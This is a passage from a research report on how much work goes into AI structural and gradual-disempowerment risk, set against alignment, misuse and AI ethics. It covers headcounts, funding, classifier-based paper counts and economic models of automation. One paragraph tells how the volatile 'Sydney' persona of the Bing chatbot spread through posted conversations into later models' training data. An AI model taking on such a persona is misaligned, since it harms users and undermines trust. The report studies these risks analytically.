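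An older review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. These included 31 on better use of human feedback and 19 on interpretability. None was mainly about multi-agent safety, though that result is partly an accident of the search.

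Delaney and colleagues warn that this understates the companies' work. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate, and had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Some relevant papers didn't qualify because the first author worked elsewhere, because DeepMind's website didn't link to them, or because their titles lacked the right keywords. The review also excluded systemic safety, meaning work on the setting in which AI operates, so even a perfect search would not have measured structural-risk research.

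The review does give a reason to expect a real gap. People know whom to blame when one company's model causes harm, but responsibility is unclear when the harm comes from several companies' systems interacting. No single company therefore gains much reputation by studying the problem, and regulators find it hard to write rules. The same reasoning applies to structural risk more broadly. But the review predates *Gradual Disempowerment* and covers only three companies, so it is more useful as history than as a current estimate.

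### Building a better list

CSET's *Identifying AI Research* describes four ways to find papers on a subject: keyword searches, the subject labels in a database, a trained classifier, and clusters of related papers. Databases have no label for structural risk, so the best substitute is to combine keywords, citations and a classifier, then have people check the results.

A keyword search could start with "gradual disempowerment", "structural risk" and "concentration of power", together with terms for AI. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They didn't measure how many relevant papers the searches missed, and they dropped some subjects, such as verifiability, because every search returned too many irrelevant results. A search for the exact phrase "gradual disempowerment" would probably reach 90% relevance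 but miss all the relevant papers written before 2025.

Researchers can look for papers that cite *Gradual Disempowerment* and *Thinking About Risks From AI*, then follow citations in both directions. *Why do we need social singularity?* links Kulveit and Kasirzadeh's papers with Krook's and with one by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which gives two more starting points. Kulveit and colleagues cite Critch and Krueger, who called in 2020 for research on the side effects of many AI systems interacting, and Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital may not be enough to keep power. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

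A citation search can turn up papers on other subjects. An interpretability researcher might mention gradual disempowerment in one sentence of an introduction, so somebody has to read each paper the search finds. The search can also miss relevant work, such as a paper by an economist who has never heard of the idea and so doesn't cite it.

A model used as a classifier can look for relevant papers that use none of the expected words or references. It needs a definition of structural risk and examples of difficult cases, such as studies of coups and forecasts of wages. If it labels each paper's purpose and mechanism separately, the same labels can produce both the strict and the broad count. Cost needn't be an obstacle, since Silva and Oduro saved about 81% by running a short prompt on every paper and a detailed prompt only on the papers the short one kept.

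The questions asked about each paper should be narrow. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* discusses scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but reports that language models did this badly and that people sometimes contradicted each other too. A question like "Does this paper study how AI changes who depends on whom?" is easier to answer consistently than "Does this paper matter?"

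Missing abstracts would also limit the classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, 51% of the more than 280 million articles in its collection have no abstract, and its coverage of recent years and of Chinese journals is incomplete. For many articles, the classifier would have little more than a title to work from, and a title such as "Labour, capital and the state" doesn't show whether the paper is about AI.

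The preprint and conference versions of *Gradual Disempowerment* should count as one paper. Matching titles catches most duplicates, but some papers are retitled. The LessWrong team couldn't retrieve 45 ICML papers because their titles had changed significantly between the first and final versions.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Even a very good classifier can badly miscount relevant papers when they are rare. Two measures describe its errors. Sensitivity, usually called recall in machine learning, is the share of relevant papers it flags, and specificity is the share of irrelevant papers it does not flag.

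Suppose a collection of 70,000 papers contains 100 on structural risk, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. It finds 80 of the 100 relevant papers but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 69,900, or about 350.

| | Structural risk | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 350 | 430 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 69,550 | 69,570 |
| **Total** | 100 | 69,900 | 70,000 |

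The classifier flags about 430 papers as work on structural risk, more than four times the true number, and only 19% of those flags are correct. Reporting that count would make the field look much less neglected than it is, even though the classifier labels about 99.5% of all the papers correctly.

If both error rates are known, a formula can recover the true total. Let N be the number of papers in the collection, F the number flagged and T the number that are truly relevant. The flagged papers consist of the relevant ones that the classifier caught and the irrelevant ones that it flagged by mistake:

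F = sensitivity × T + (1 − specificity) × (N − T)

Solving for T gives

T = (F − (1 − specificity) × N) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, that is

T = (430 − 0.005 × 70,000) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 80 / 0.795 ≈ 100

For a rare subject, this formula is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the classifier flags 430 papers, the true total is 13 if its specificity is 99.4% and 188 if it is 99.6%. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would mean reading about 19,000 irrelevant papers, which nobody is likely to do.

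It's much easier to read the 430 flagged papers. That removes the false alarms directly, so specificity no longer matters, and the only remaining correction is for the papers that the classifier missed:

T = relevant papers among those flagged / sensitivity = 80 / 0.8 = 100

The same calculation works when researchers have checked only a sample of the flagged papers and know what share of them are relevant, which is called precision. ETO reports a precision of 73.1% and a sensitivity of 79.8% for its AI safety classifier. Applied to its 45,000 articles, those rates give

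45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 41,000

ETO's false alarms and missed papers nearly cancel out, so the correction is small. But ETO measured these error rates on a set of articles drawn partly from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety papers were probably more common in that set than in AI research as a whole, which would make the precision look better than it is in practice. The labels used as correct answers were also uncertain, since a second person who independently labelled 256 of the articles agreed with the first label on only 75% of them.

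Researchers could estimate the classifier's sensitivity for structural risk by collecting 50 papers they already know are relevant and counting how many it flags. If it flags 40, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. With 80 relevant papers found, the total would be between about 90 and 120, a much narrower range than 13 to 188.

If the 50 test papers all cite *Gradual Disempowerment* and use its vocabulary, the classifier will find them easily, so its measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected total too low. The test should include papers like Korinek and Stiglitz's, which address the problem in the language of economics.

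Checking a random sample of the unflagged papers reveals very little about how many relevant ones the classifier missed. In the example, 1,000 random papers from the unflagged pile would contain an average of 0.3 relevant ones. Finding none would still be consistent with about 200 missed papers in the whole pile. It's better to sample where misses are most likely, such as among papers that the classifier almost flagged and those on multi-agent systems, labour or public administration.

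## Deciding how much work in other fields to credit

The strict counts of people, money and papers leave out almost everyone who studies wages, taxation, monopoly or the history of the state. An economist could fairly object that structural risk looks neglected only because the counts exclude people who study it under other names. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they expect work on gradual disempowerment to draw on economics, political science, sociology, anthropology and several other fields. But a field can study the right subject and still reach conclusions that would stop being true once AI had replaced people, so how much credit it deserves depends largely on how many of its conclusions would still hold.

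### Five questions and one test

Gradual disempowerment raises at least five questions that established fields already study.

| Question | Main fields | What they usually take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| How much of total income goes to labour? | Labour economics, growth theory | There will always be work for which employers need people |
| How far do states depend on taxpayers and soldiers? | Political science, historical sociology | Governments need people's money, work and obedience |
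| How much power do a few companies hold? | Competition law, industrial economics | Customers and workers are people, and regulators can restrain firms |
| What shapes beliefs and customs? | Cultural evolution, sociology | Ideas need people to carry them |
| How does failure spread from one system to another? | Financial economics, network science | Failure is a visible event, and somebody outside can step in |

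The test for each field is whether its results would still hold if human labour were no longer needed. "Labour" here includes the work of soldiers, officials and people who pass on ideas, as well as company jobs. The test follows from the argument for gradual disempowerment, because if institutions treat people well mainly because they need them, evidence from societies that need people can't show how institutions would treat people they no longer need. A result can fail this test and still be correct about the present, or about the next ten years.

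### Labour's share of income

Economists have already identified assumptions that change their results. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), labour's share of income in growth models can stay stable even as AI becomes able to do more jobs, provided that progress isn't too fast. The share collapses only if machines can eventually do every job. Two papers that share an author show how much the conclusions depend on which case a paper assumes.

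Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is the paper that applies well here. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all valuable work, including physical work through the machines they control, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

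In Restrepo's model, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. A worker is then worth the computing power that it would take to replace her. Her wage stays above zero, because that computing power could be doing something else, and wages on average are higher than before. But they stop rising with the economy. Once computers can do the bottleneck work, labour's share of income can be no larger than

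H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing power needed to replicate everybody's work and Q is all the computing power in the economy.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations per second and that all existing computers together can perform about 10²¹. If replacing one person takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, H for 8 billion people is 8 × 10²⁵. Q, at about 10²¹, is still tiny by comparison, so under the formula labour could get nearly all income. Labour could get at most half if Q grew to equal H, and at most 1% if Q grew to 100 times H, even if people were well paid by today's standards.

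This result passes the test because it starts from a world that can do without human labour. It also bears on the state, since Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include national security and policing. But he assumes competitive markets, in which people and computers earn what they add to output and nobody is powerful enough to change the terms. Someone worried about power would want to know what happens when the owners of the computers are that powerful. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, which he discloses.)

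Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) is the paper that doesn't carry over to gradual disempowerment. Automation displaces workers from some tasks, but the economy also creates new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage, and these bring labour back. In their framework, new tasks always raise labour's share of income. Using industry-level data, they attribute the slow growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

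If AI can also do the new tasks more cheaply, creating tasks no longer restores demand for labour. Restrepo argues that people would still have jobs, because they would have a comparative advantage in something even if AI were better at everything, but that nobody would pay them more than the cost of computers that could do the same work. If computers did some of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, the computers' part would keep growing while the people's part stayed the same size and limited total output. It would then be worth using computers for the people's part too.

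The 2019 paper still deserves some credit. Its method of separating displacement from new tasks could provide an early warning if the effect of new tasks kept shrinking. But the paper is reassuring only if people keep getting the new tasks, and gradual disempowerment would end that. Restrepo worked on both papers, so it would be a mistake to give the same credit to every paper by one economist, let alone to every economist.

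Other economists question whether human labour will ever become unnecessary:

- *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds one essential physical task that machines can never do. Output combines cognitive and physical work in the Cobb–Douglas form, where each input's share of income equals its exponent. If the exponent on physical work is 0.2, labour keeps 20% of income however much computing power there is.
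- *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what AI produces. Companies that deploy AI without enough checking get output that looks useful but drains the economy's capital.
- *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy that approaches full automation. The set of tasks that need people shrinks, but each remaining task can become more valuable. If the set halves while the income from each remaining task triples, total labour income rises by half.

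These papers fail the test as stated, because in all of them people remain necessary for something. They are still relevant, because the rest of the argument matters only if its premise is right. The verification paper may even support the worry about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee closely. An economy that needs human checkers, but where there is an incentive to skip the checking, would leave people with little control.

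Some labour economics studies wages rather than human influence. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share of income is too high to maximise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise pay. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to labour's falling share. All 12 economies still rely on human workers, so the estimates can't show what would happen without them. Even if the pattern continued, it would fit what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but lose influence. Autor and Kausik also expect a falling share to cause social and political problems.

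According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), land was the bottleneck in farming societies, and most people lived near subsistence. Industrialisation made labour the bottleneck, and the average return to labour grew about 20-fold. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), there is no reason to expect labour to remain the bottleneck, and the paper proposes giving a small share of the growing output to workers whose labour has lost its value. A small share of a huge economy could be worth more than today's wages, but economics alone can't answer whether a government would keep paying it, which is a question for political science.

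### States, companies and culture

Much of the evidence about states concerns what governments gave people in exchange for their help. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Margaret Levi's work on taxation, which found that even basic functions of democratic states depend on most people complying willingly. South Korea and Taiwan, two further examples, had autocratic governments that invested in education and the rule of law, and both became democracies about two generations later.

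If states no longer needed workers, soldiers or willing taxpayers, the encouraging findings of this historical research would not carry over. If governments made concessions because they needed people, the same mechanism might lead them to make fewer once they don't. This kind of research therefore deserves more credit as a source of warnings than of solutions. Even the warning goes beyond the evidence, because historians have never been able to study a state without human soldiers and officials.

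Work on competition law carries over better. Lina Khan's 2017 article "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" argued that American law paid too much attention to consumer prices, because a company can keep prices low while it gains control of infrastructure that its rivals depend on. That argument doesn't depend on the company employing people, and it would apply equally to a company that sold computing power to every other firm. Research on employers' power to hold down wages would carry over much less well, because that power matters less to people whom nobody wants to hire.

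The usual remedies may not carry over either. Competition authorities can break up a company or open its infrastructure to rivals, but a market with 20 competing AI companies could replace people as quickly as one with two, and competition might even speed this up. 80,000 Hours' estimate that tens of people work on AI and concentrated power leaves out those who study concentrated power in general. The two groups do differ, though less here than for most of the other questions.

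For culture, Kulveit and colleagues rely on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. The general theory would still apply if AI systems created and passed on most of the variants, but the safeguard against harmful ideas would fail, because it depends on those ideas losing their human carriers.

Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023, is already a small example of culture spreading with the help of machines. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company. They say Sydney did little harm. But it spread partly because models could reproduce it easily, and there is no reason for a theory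 of how humans carry culture to include that factor.

### How failures spread

Research on financial crises passes the test with almost no changes. In a 2015 paper on financial networks, Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed that dense connections between banks make the system more stable when losses are small, because many banks share the losses, but spread failure when losses are large enough. The mathematics is the same whether people or AI agents run the banks.

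But research can pass the test and still not be relevant. A bank fails on a particular day, when it can't pay what it owes, while the failures that worry Kulveit and colleagues spread less visibly. A company uses its profits to win favourable laws, which increase its profits, and every institution goes on operating. A model of defaults would miss this. Financial economists may have useful tools for studying AI agents that all make the same mistake at once, but a slow loss of influence would need a different measure of failure.

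No single field covers the connections between the five questions, and each field's remedies often depend on something another field would have to supply. Economists propose payments to workers, which require a willing government. Political scientists explain that willingness by the government's need for taxpayers, which is again a question for economics. A competition authority can restrain the companies only if it has the support of politicians those companies haven't captured. Adding up the good work on each question separately would therefore overstate how much of the whole problem people are studying.

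### How far AI ethics and AI safety overlap

AI ethics is another candidate for credit, and two large studies have examined how closely it relates to AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the words that distinguish the ethics papers in their study from the safety papers. They found that the ethics papers deal mainly with the social and systemic impacts of AI, and the safety papers mainly with the technical capabilities of models.

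Ethicists mostly study algorithmic bias, unfairness and harm to particular people, so their work does not necessarily cover structural risk. A biased hiring system, for example, can do serious harm without making employers any less dependent on workers. The words found almost exclusively in the ethics papers reflect this focus, and include "disparity", "injustice" and "recourse" (a way to challenge a decision).

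Some of the ethics work is closer to structural risk. Ethicists write much more about labour conditions than safety researchers do, and they write almost everything about software that manages people at work. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found attempts to imagine the world after AGI only among the safety papers. Studying structural risk requires both kinds of knowledge, and the two groups rarely discuss each other's work.

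Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read AI safety and AI ethics papers and score how directly each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of the 3,536 papers with full text available, 95.4% scored low on both. Only 91 papers, or 2.6%, discussed the other field's positions at any length, and 32 of those did so mainly to reject them. A simpler measure gave similar results, with 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referring to the other field.

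The percentages make the scores look more certain than they are. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, they agreed only modestly with the model (kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the second pair of figures is less independent than a normal check. Even so, a great many scores would have to be wrong for the true share to be below half instead of 95%.

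Structural topics did appear in work that spans AI safety and AI ethics, but some appeared much more often than others. Of the 163 papers that scored high on either measure, about one in seven discussed how competition undermines safety precautions, while only six dealt with collusion, correlated failures or failures of coordination between AI systems. The count of six leaves out work on these problems by safety researchers who never mention ethics, so it measures the overlap between the two fields rather than the total amount of research.

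For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) selected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author by the keywords in their papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of links join authors from the same field. If authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about half.

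The 83.1% figure needs careful reading. It covers only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Of these, 51% had keywords from both fields and counted as "mixed". Roytburg and Miller don't say how they treated links to mixed authors, but their figures suggest an answer. They give 73.5% as the same-field share for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. For every link between the two fields, that implies about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and

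(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

The calculation therefore gives the correct overall figure without any mixed authors. The same arithmetic reproduces their figure of 71.2% for a second network, which links papers that share an author. They either left mixed authors out or assigned them to one side. If mixed authors were left out, 83.1% describes collaboration among the more specialised half of the authors, and "four out of five collaborations" is too strong.

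Their other results also show a weaker divide than the headline result does. Within five links, a safety author can reach 16.9% of ethics authors, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But an ethics author can reach only 15.0% of other ethics authors, so ethicists are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. With randomly shuffled labels the figure is 52.9%, so the shape of the network would produce most of that concentration even without a divide.

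Co-authorship also misses people who can know each other's work well without ever writing a paper together, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. Their keywords create another problem for structural risk, because "economic displacement" and "power asymmetry" are on the ethics list while "race to the bottom" and "AI arms race" are on the safety list. Someone who studied how a race between companies displaces workers could be classed as a mixed author without belonging to either community.

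Both studies compare ethics with safety, and neither shows whether AI safety researchers read economists or political scientists. The citations in this section suggest that some do, but they are too few to show how common this is. Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek, Stiglitz and Tilly. Restrepo cites Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* as one of several attempts to imagine an economy with AGI.

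### Why unread work can leave a gap

Suppose a political scientist has shown which constitutional rules kept oil-rich governments answerable to their citizens. A team designing a tax on AI companies could use that result to decide who should control the revenue. If nobody on the team has heard of it, the result does nothing to lower the risk, and the team may repeat the research or, worse, choose a rule that has already failed somewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety can similarly reinvent each other's concepts without citing them.

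Filling this kind of gap might take a good literature review, a joint workshop or a political scientist on the team, all of which cost far less than redoing decades of research. Funders might pay to redo that research if they count only direct work, and might not fund even these smaller projects if they give the existing work full credit.

If AI safety researchers rarely cite work from another field, that doesn't prove the work goes unused. Economists advise finance ministries and competition lawyers advise regulators, so their work can affect policy without any AI safety researcher knowing about it.

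### Turning credit into a number

A credit weight expresses all this as a fraction. It is the amount of direct work that one unit of adjacent work is worth:

effective resources = direct work + (size of field 1 × its weight) + (size of field 2 × its weight) + …

If there are 15 FTEs of direct work (the unadjusted strict figure from the headcount) and 2,000 FTEs in adjacent fields (an invented figure), the estimate depends almost entirely on the weight given to the adjacent work.

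| Credit weight | Credit for adjacent work (FTEs) | Effective total (FTEs) | Adjacent share of total | Effect of doubling direct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0% | +100% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 35 | 57% | +43% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 215 | 93% | +7% |

A careful headcount of direct work matters a great deal if work in other fields gets a weight of zero, but hardly at all if it gets a weight of 0.1. Two people who agree on every name in the count could still reach totals that differ sixfold if one uses a weight of 0.01 and the other uses 0.1.

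There is a decent case for giving this work a high weight. Adjacent fields have data, methods and trained people that a new field would need years to build up, and they have decades of past results that a count of current staff leaves out. Their members can also change subject quickly. Restrepo, for example, wrote his chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI only six years after a paper in which new tasks restored demand for labour. If the remedies turn out to be taxes, competition rules and better elections, people who understand those subjects will do much of the useful work, whatever they call it.

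People who would give work in other fields little credit can point out that most of it assumes that somebody needs human labour. Work that drops this assumption is often about people's income rather than their influence. No field usually studies the connections between the economy, the state and culture. Someone hired to study gradual disempowerment also works on it full time, while a labour economist might produce one relevant result in a career without knowing that it bears on this risk.

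One way to choose a weight less arbitrarily is to break it into parts that people can check. Suppose that 20% of a field's work concerns one of the five questions, 25% of that passes the test, and 40% of what passes reaches somebody who could use it. The weight is then

0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.02

With 2,000 adjacent FTEs, that adds 40 to the 15, for a total of 55. These percentages are invented too, but a researcher could estimate the first two by reading a random sample of a few hundred papers. The third is harder to estimate and would probably require asking policy staff and AI researchers what they had read. If better reviews and joint projects raised the third percentage from 40% to 80%, the total would rise from 55 to 95, even with no new studies.

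For a whole field, a weight of 0.01 is more plausible than 0.1. A weight of 0.1 would mean that ten typical labour economists or political scientists contribute as much as one person working full time on structural risk, which is hard to believe when so many of their results depend on people being needed. But the few whose work does carry over should be weighted separately. If 20 of the 2,000 study economies that can do without labour and deserve a weight of 0.5, they add 10 FTEs. The other 1,980 add about 20 at a weight of 0.01, bringing the total to 45. Anyone who publishes such a total should include the weights so that readers who disagree can substitute their own.

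## Comparing the totals with alignment, misuse and AI ethics

Comparing people, money and papers across the four areas requires twelve figures or ranges, but the evidence supports only seven. In the table, the low end of each range is based on a strict definition of the area and the high end on a broad one.

| Area | People (FTEs, September 2025) | Money ($ million, 2025) | Conference papers (2020–2025) |
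|---|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | 15–72 (poor) | 1.9–11.5 (poor) | |
| Technical alignment | 455–1,000 (fair) | 351, broad only (poor) | 585–1,346 (fair) |
| Misuse | | | 12–685 (poor) |
| AI ethics | | | 3,277–4,226 (good) |

The word in brackets grades the evidence. "Good" means a systematic count whose labels have passed a meaningful check. "Fair" means an organised estimate with known gaps. "Poor" means the figure depends mostly on guesswork, or measures something slightly different from the quantity named in the column heading.

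The $351 million for alignment is what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so it covers more than alignment but only one funder. In a chart, 80,000 Hours puts spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion a year, well above the $566 million that Manifund's listed funders gave to all of AI safety in 2025. The table omits the $1 billion figure because it may include what AI companies spend on their own staff, which the structural figure leaves out.

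The nearest thing to a headcount for AI ethics is a count of authors. Roytburg and Miller found 7,264 people whose papers matched only ethics keywords, but only 1,003 of them wrote two or more papers. The same collection has 9,634 authors who matched only safety keywords, about 16 times McAleese's estimate of technical safety FTEs, so author counts can't be used as counts of full-time staff.

The cells for misuse are empty because the sources don't cover most of the people and money devoted to it. Macroscopic, for example, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025. Its priorities include AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, but Manifund doesn't break down the total by priority. Structural risk has no figure for papers because neither of the main conference counts has a category for it.

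### Use the same boundary for every area

The easiest way to get a misleading ratio is to count structural risk strictly and the other areas loosely. This can happen without intent to exaggerate, because someone who cares about structural risk will check each group and reject the doubtful ones, then copy the alignment total from somebody else's list.

The total for misuse depends heavily on what counts as work on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that pandemic prevention receives $1 billion a year in philanthropic funding, and that total spending on preventing the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. If all the philanthropic money counted as work on misuse, because AI might help somebody design a pathogen, misuse would have at least 87 times as much money as structural risk. But an equally loose definition of structural work would add the budgets of competition authorities and election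 commissions to the structural total, since both help to keep power in check.

Two studies that classified some of the same papers show how much the ratio of ethics to safety work depends on definitions. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also labelled. Roytburg and Miller labelled 2,091 of these as ethics, 1,882 as safety and the rest as explainability, so ethics was 1.1 times the size of safety. In their first stage of labelling, Silva and Oduro classified about 1,940 of the same papers as ethics and 680 as safety, which makes ethics 2.9 times as large. The ethics totals are similar, but Silva and Oduro's safety total is nearly two-thirds smaller because they define safety more narrowly.

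Paper counts are the only measure available for the other three areas, so they are used here to test how the comparison changes when the boundaries of all four areas move together. As a stand-in for structural risk, the table below uses a strict figure of 46 safety papers on policy, multi-agent systems and forecasting, and a broad figure that adds 303 ethics papers on misinformation, labour, societal impact and the public sector.

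| Area | Strict | Multiple of structural stand-in | Broad | Multiple of structural stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural stand-in | 46 | 1 | 349 | 1 |
| Technical alignment | 585 | 13 | 1,346 | 3.9 |
| Misuse | 12 | 0.3 | 685 | 2.0 |
| AI ethics | 3,277 | 71 | 4,226 | 12 |

These multiples depend heavily on where the boundaries are drawn. Misuse is a quarter of the size of the stand-in when the boundaries are strict and twice its size when they are broad. Comparing the strict stand-in with the broad ethics total would give a ratio of 92, larger than either the strict-to-strict or the broad-to-broad ratio. The multiples don't measure how neglected structural risk is, because many papers in the stand-in have nothing to do with who holds power.

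### Work that belongs to two areas

The broad column counts the 303 ethics papers twice, once under structural risk and once under ethics. Removing them from ethics would lower the ethics multiple only slightly, from 12 to 11, but removing them from the structural stand-in instead would raise it to 92.

When two areas overlap, the way shared work is counted makes a much larger proportional difference to the smaller area's total. Roytburg and Miller count 609 papers that match both safety and ethics keywords, 2,874 that match only safety and 2,959 that match only ethics. Because the two fields are close in size, their totals are almost equal whether the shared papers count for neither, for both, or half for each.

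Five groups, with 23 FTEs in total, appear in both the broad structural headcount of 72 and McAleese's technical total of 604.

| Where the 23 FTEs go | Structural | Technical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 604 | 8.4 |
| Structural only | 72 | 581 | 8.1 |
| Technical only | 49 | 604 | 12.3 |
| Half to each | 60.5 | 592.5 | 9.8 |

Moving these people changes the technical total by 4% and the structural total by about a third. For a ratio, it is best to split each person between the two areas by how they spend their time, or equally if that isn't known. The same rule should apply to every pair of areas. Otherwise, an estimator may be tempted to assign every doubtful project to the field they want to look crowded.

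### Figures from different years

Applying McAleese's estimate of 21% annual growth in technical safety would raise the alignment headcount from 455 in September 2025 to about 550 in September 2026. But there is no growth rate for structural risk, and updating only the alignment figure would make structural risk look a fifth more neglected by comparison simply because one figure was newer. It's better to leave both figures at September 2025 until somebody can recount them.

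Grant totals can change after the year ends. According to Manifund, the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in the two weeks to 1 October 2026, apparently because the foundation re-dated or reclassified some grants. The $12 million drop is larger than the upper estimate for structural risk. Anyone who copies a figure from a grants database should record the date they looked it up.

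The Future of Life Institute's call on power concentration is a harder case. It contributes $1 million to $4 million to the structural total for 2025, but its 13 winners can't all be on the institute's list of grants for that year, which Manifund reports has only eight entries. If none of their grants belongs to 2025, the structural range falls to between $0.9 million and $7.5 million.

The 2026 total for structural risk could be much higher than the 2025 total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2026, but the track recommended $31.2 million. In 2025, that track's judges recommended most of the fund's money for structural risk. The same share may not have gone to structural risk in 2026, but comparing a 2025 structural figure with a 2026 alignment figure could be especially misleading.

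Silva and Oduro found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over six years, although safety had overtaken ethics by 2025. The six-year total is more useful for judging how much has already been written, and the latest year's count for judging how crowded a field is now. The comparison also depends on which conferences are counted. Without the three conferences on ethics and society, safety had 1.5 times as many papers as ethics in 2025.

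### When the measures disagree

AI ethics has more papers than all of AI safety, but the dedicated grants that are easy to find are small, so the field seems much more neglected when measured by grants than by papers. This is most likely because universities pay many ethicists' salaries, which grant lists don't show.

Structural risk looks more neglected when measured by funding than by headcount. Its strict headcount is about 3% of alignment's. Its estimated funding is 0.5% to 3% of Coefficient Giving's $351 million, and other funders also pay for alignment. Part of the difference may be real, since historians and political theorists don't need expensive chips. Part of it arises because the $351 million covers a broad range of work.

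Averaging the measures would hide these explanations and count some resources twice, because grants pay for people and people write papers. A funder should start with the funding totals, then check whether salaries from other sources already cover the work. Someone choosing a research topic will learn more from the number of people working on it and from reading what they've written. If the measures differ by a factor of ten, readers should first check whether they cover the same work.

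### The ratio of alignment to structural risk

People are the only measure with both a strict and a broad figure for structural risk and alignment. Someone looking for a quick comparison would probably take McAleese's technical total of about 600 as the low figure for alignment and 80,000 Hours' 1,000 as the high one. The structural count runs from 15 to 72. The smallest possible ratio divides the low alignment figure by the high structural one, and the largest does the opposite:

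600 / 72 ≈ 8

1,000 / 15 ≈ 67

Dividing the totals gives alignment about 8 to 67 times as many people as structural and gradual-disempowerment risk, but both ratios compare groups counted by different criteria. The higher ratio uses an alignment figure that seems to include campaigners and officials, but counts only three organisations, chosen for their main purpose, on the other side. The lower ratio uses only the technical total for alignment, but counts everyone at eight groups, some of which do mostly other work.

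The next table replaces 600 with 455, the stricter alignment count from the headcount section.

| | Alignment, strict (455) | Alignment, broad (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **Structural risk, strict (15)** | 30 | 67 |
| **Structural risk, broad (72)** | 6 | 14 |

When both fields are counted the same way, alignment is 30 times larger on the strict count and 14 times larger on the broad one. Most of the gap between the ratios of 6 and 67 comes from comparing a strict count of one field with a broad count of the other. The range of 14 to 30 is a better summary, but it is not a confidence interval, and the true ratio could easily fall outside it if the staff estimates are wrong.

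80,000 Hours' figures allow a rough check. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control and "only tens" focus directly on AI-enabled concentration of power. If "tens" means between 20 and 90, the ratio is between 11 and 50. This isn't independent evidence, since the 1,000 comes from McAleese, but a ratio of 2 or 500 would have been more worrying.

### Which assumption changes the ratio most

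Starting with the strict ratio of 30 and changing one number at a time shows which input matters most. Some of these changes deliberately make the boundaries unequal, to test how much each one can affect the result.

| What changes | Structural FTEs | Alignment FTEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 455 | 30 |
| The three strict groups spend half their time on structural risk | 7.5 | 455 | 61 |
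| The list missed five structural researchers | 20 | 455 | 23 |
| A quarter of the staff at five broader groups also count | 29 | 455 | 16 |
| All the staff at those five groups count | 72 | 455 | 6 |
| Miscellaneous technical research doesn't count as alignment | 15 | 265 | 18 |
| The list missed a third of alignment researchers | 15 | 683 | 46 |
| The list missed half of alignment researchers | 15 | 910 | 61 |
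| Alignment has 80,000 Hours' 1,000 people | 15 | 1,000 | 67 |

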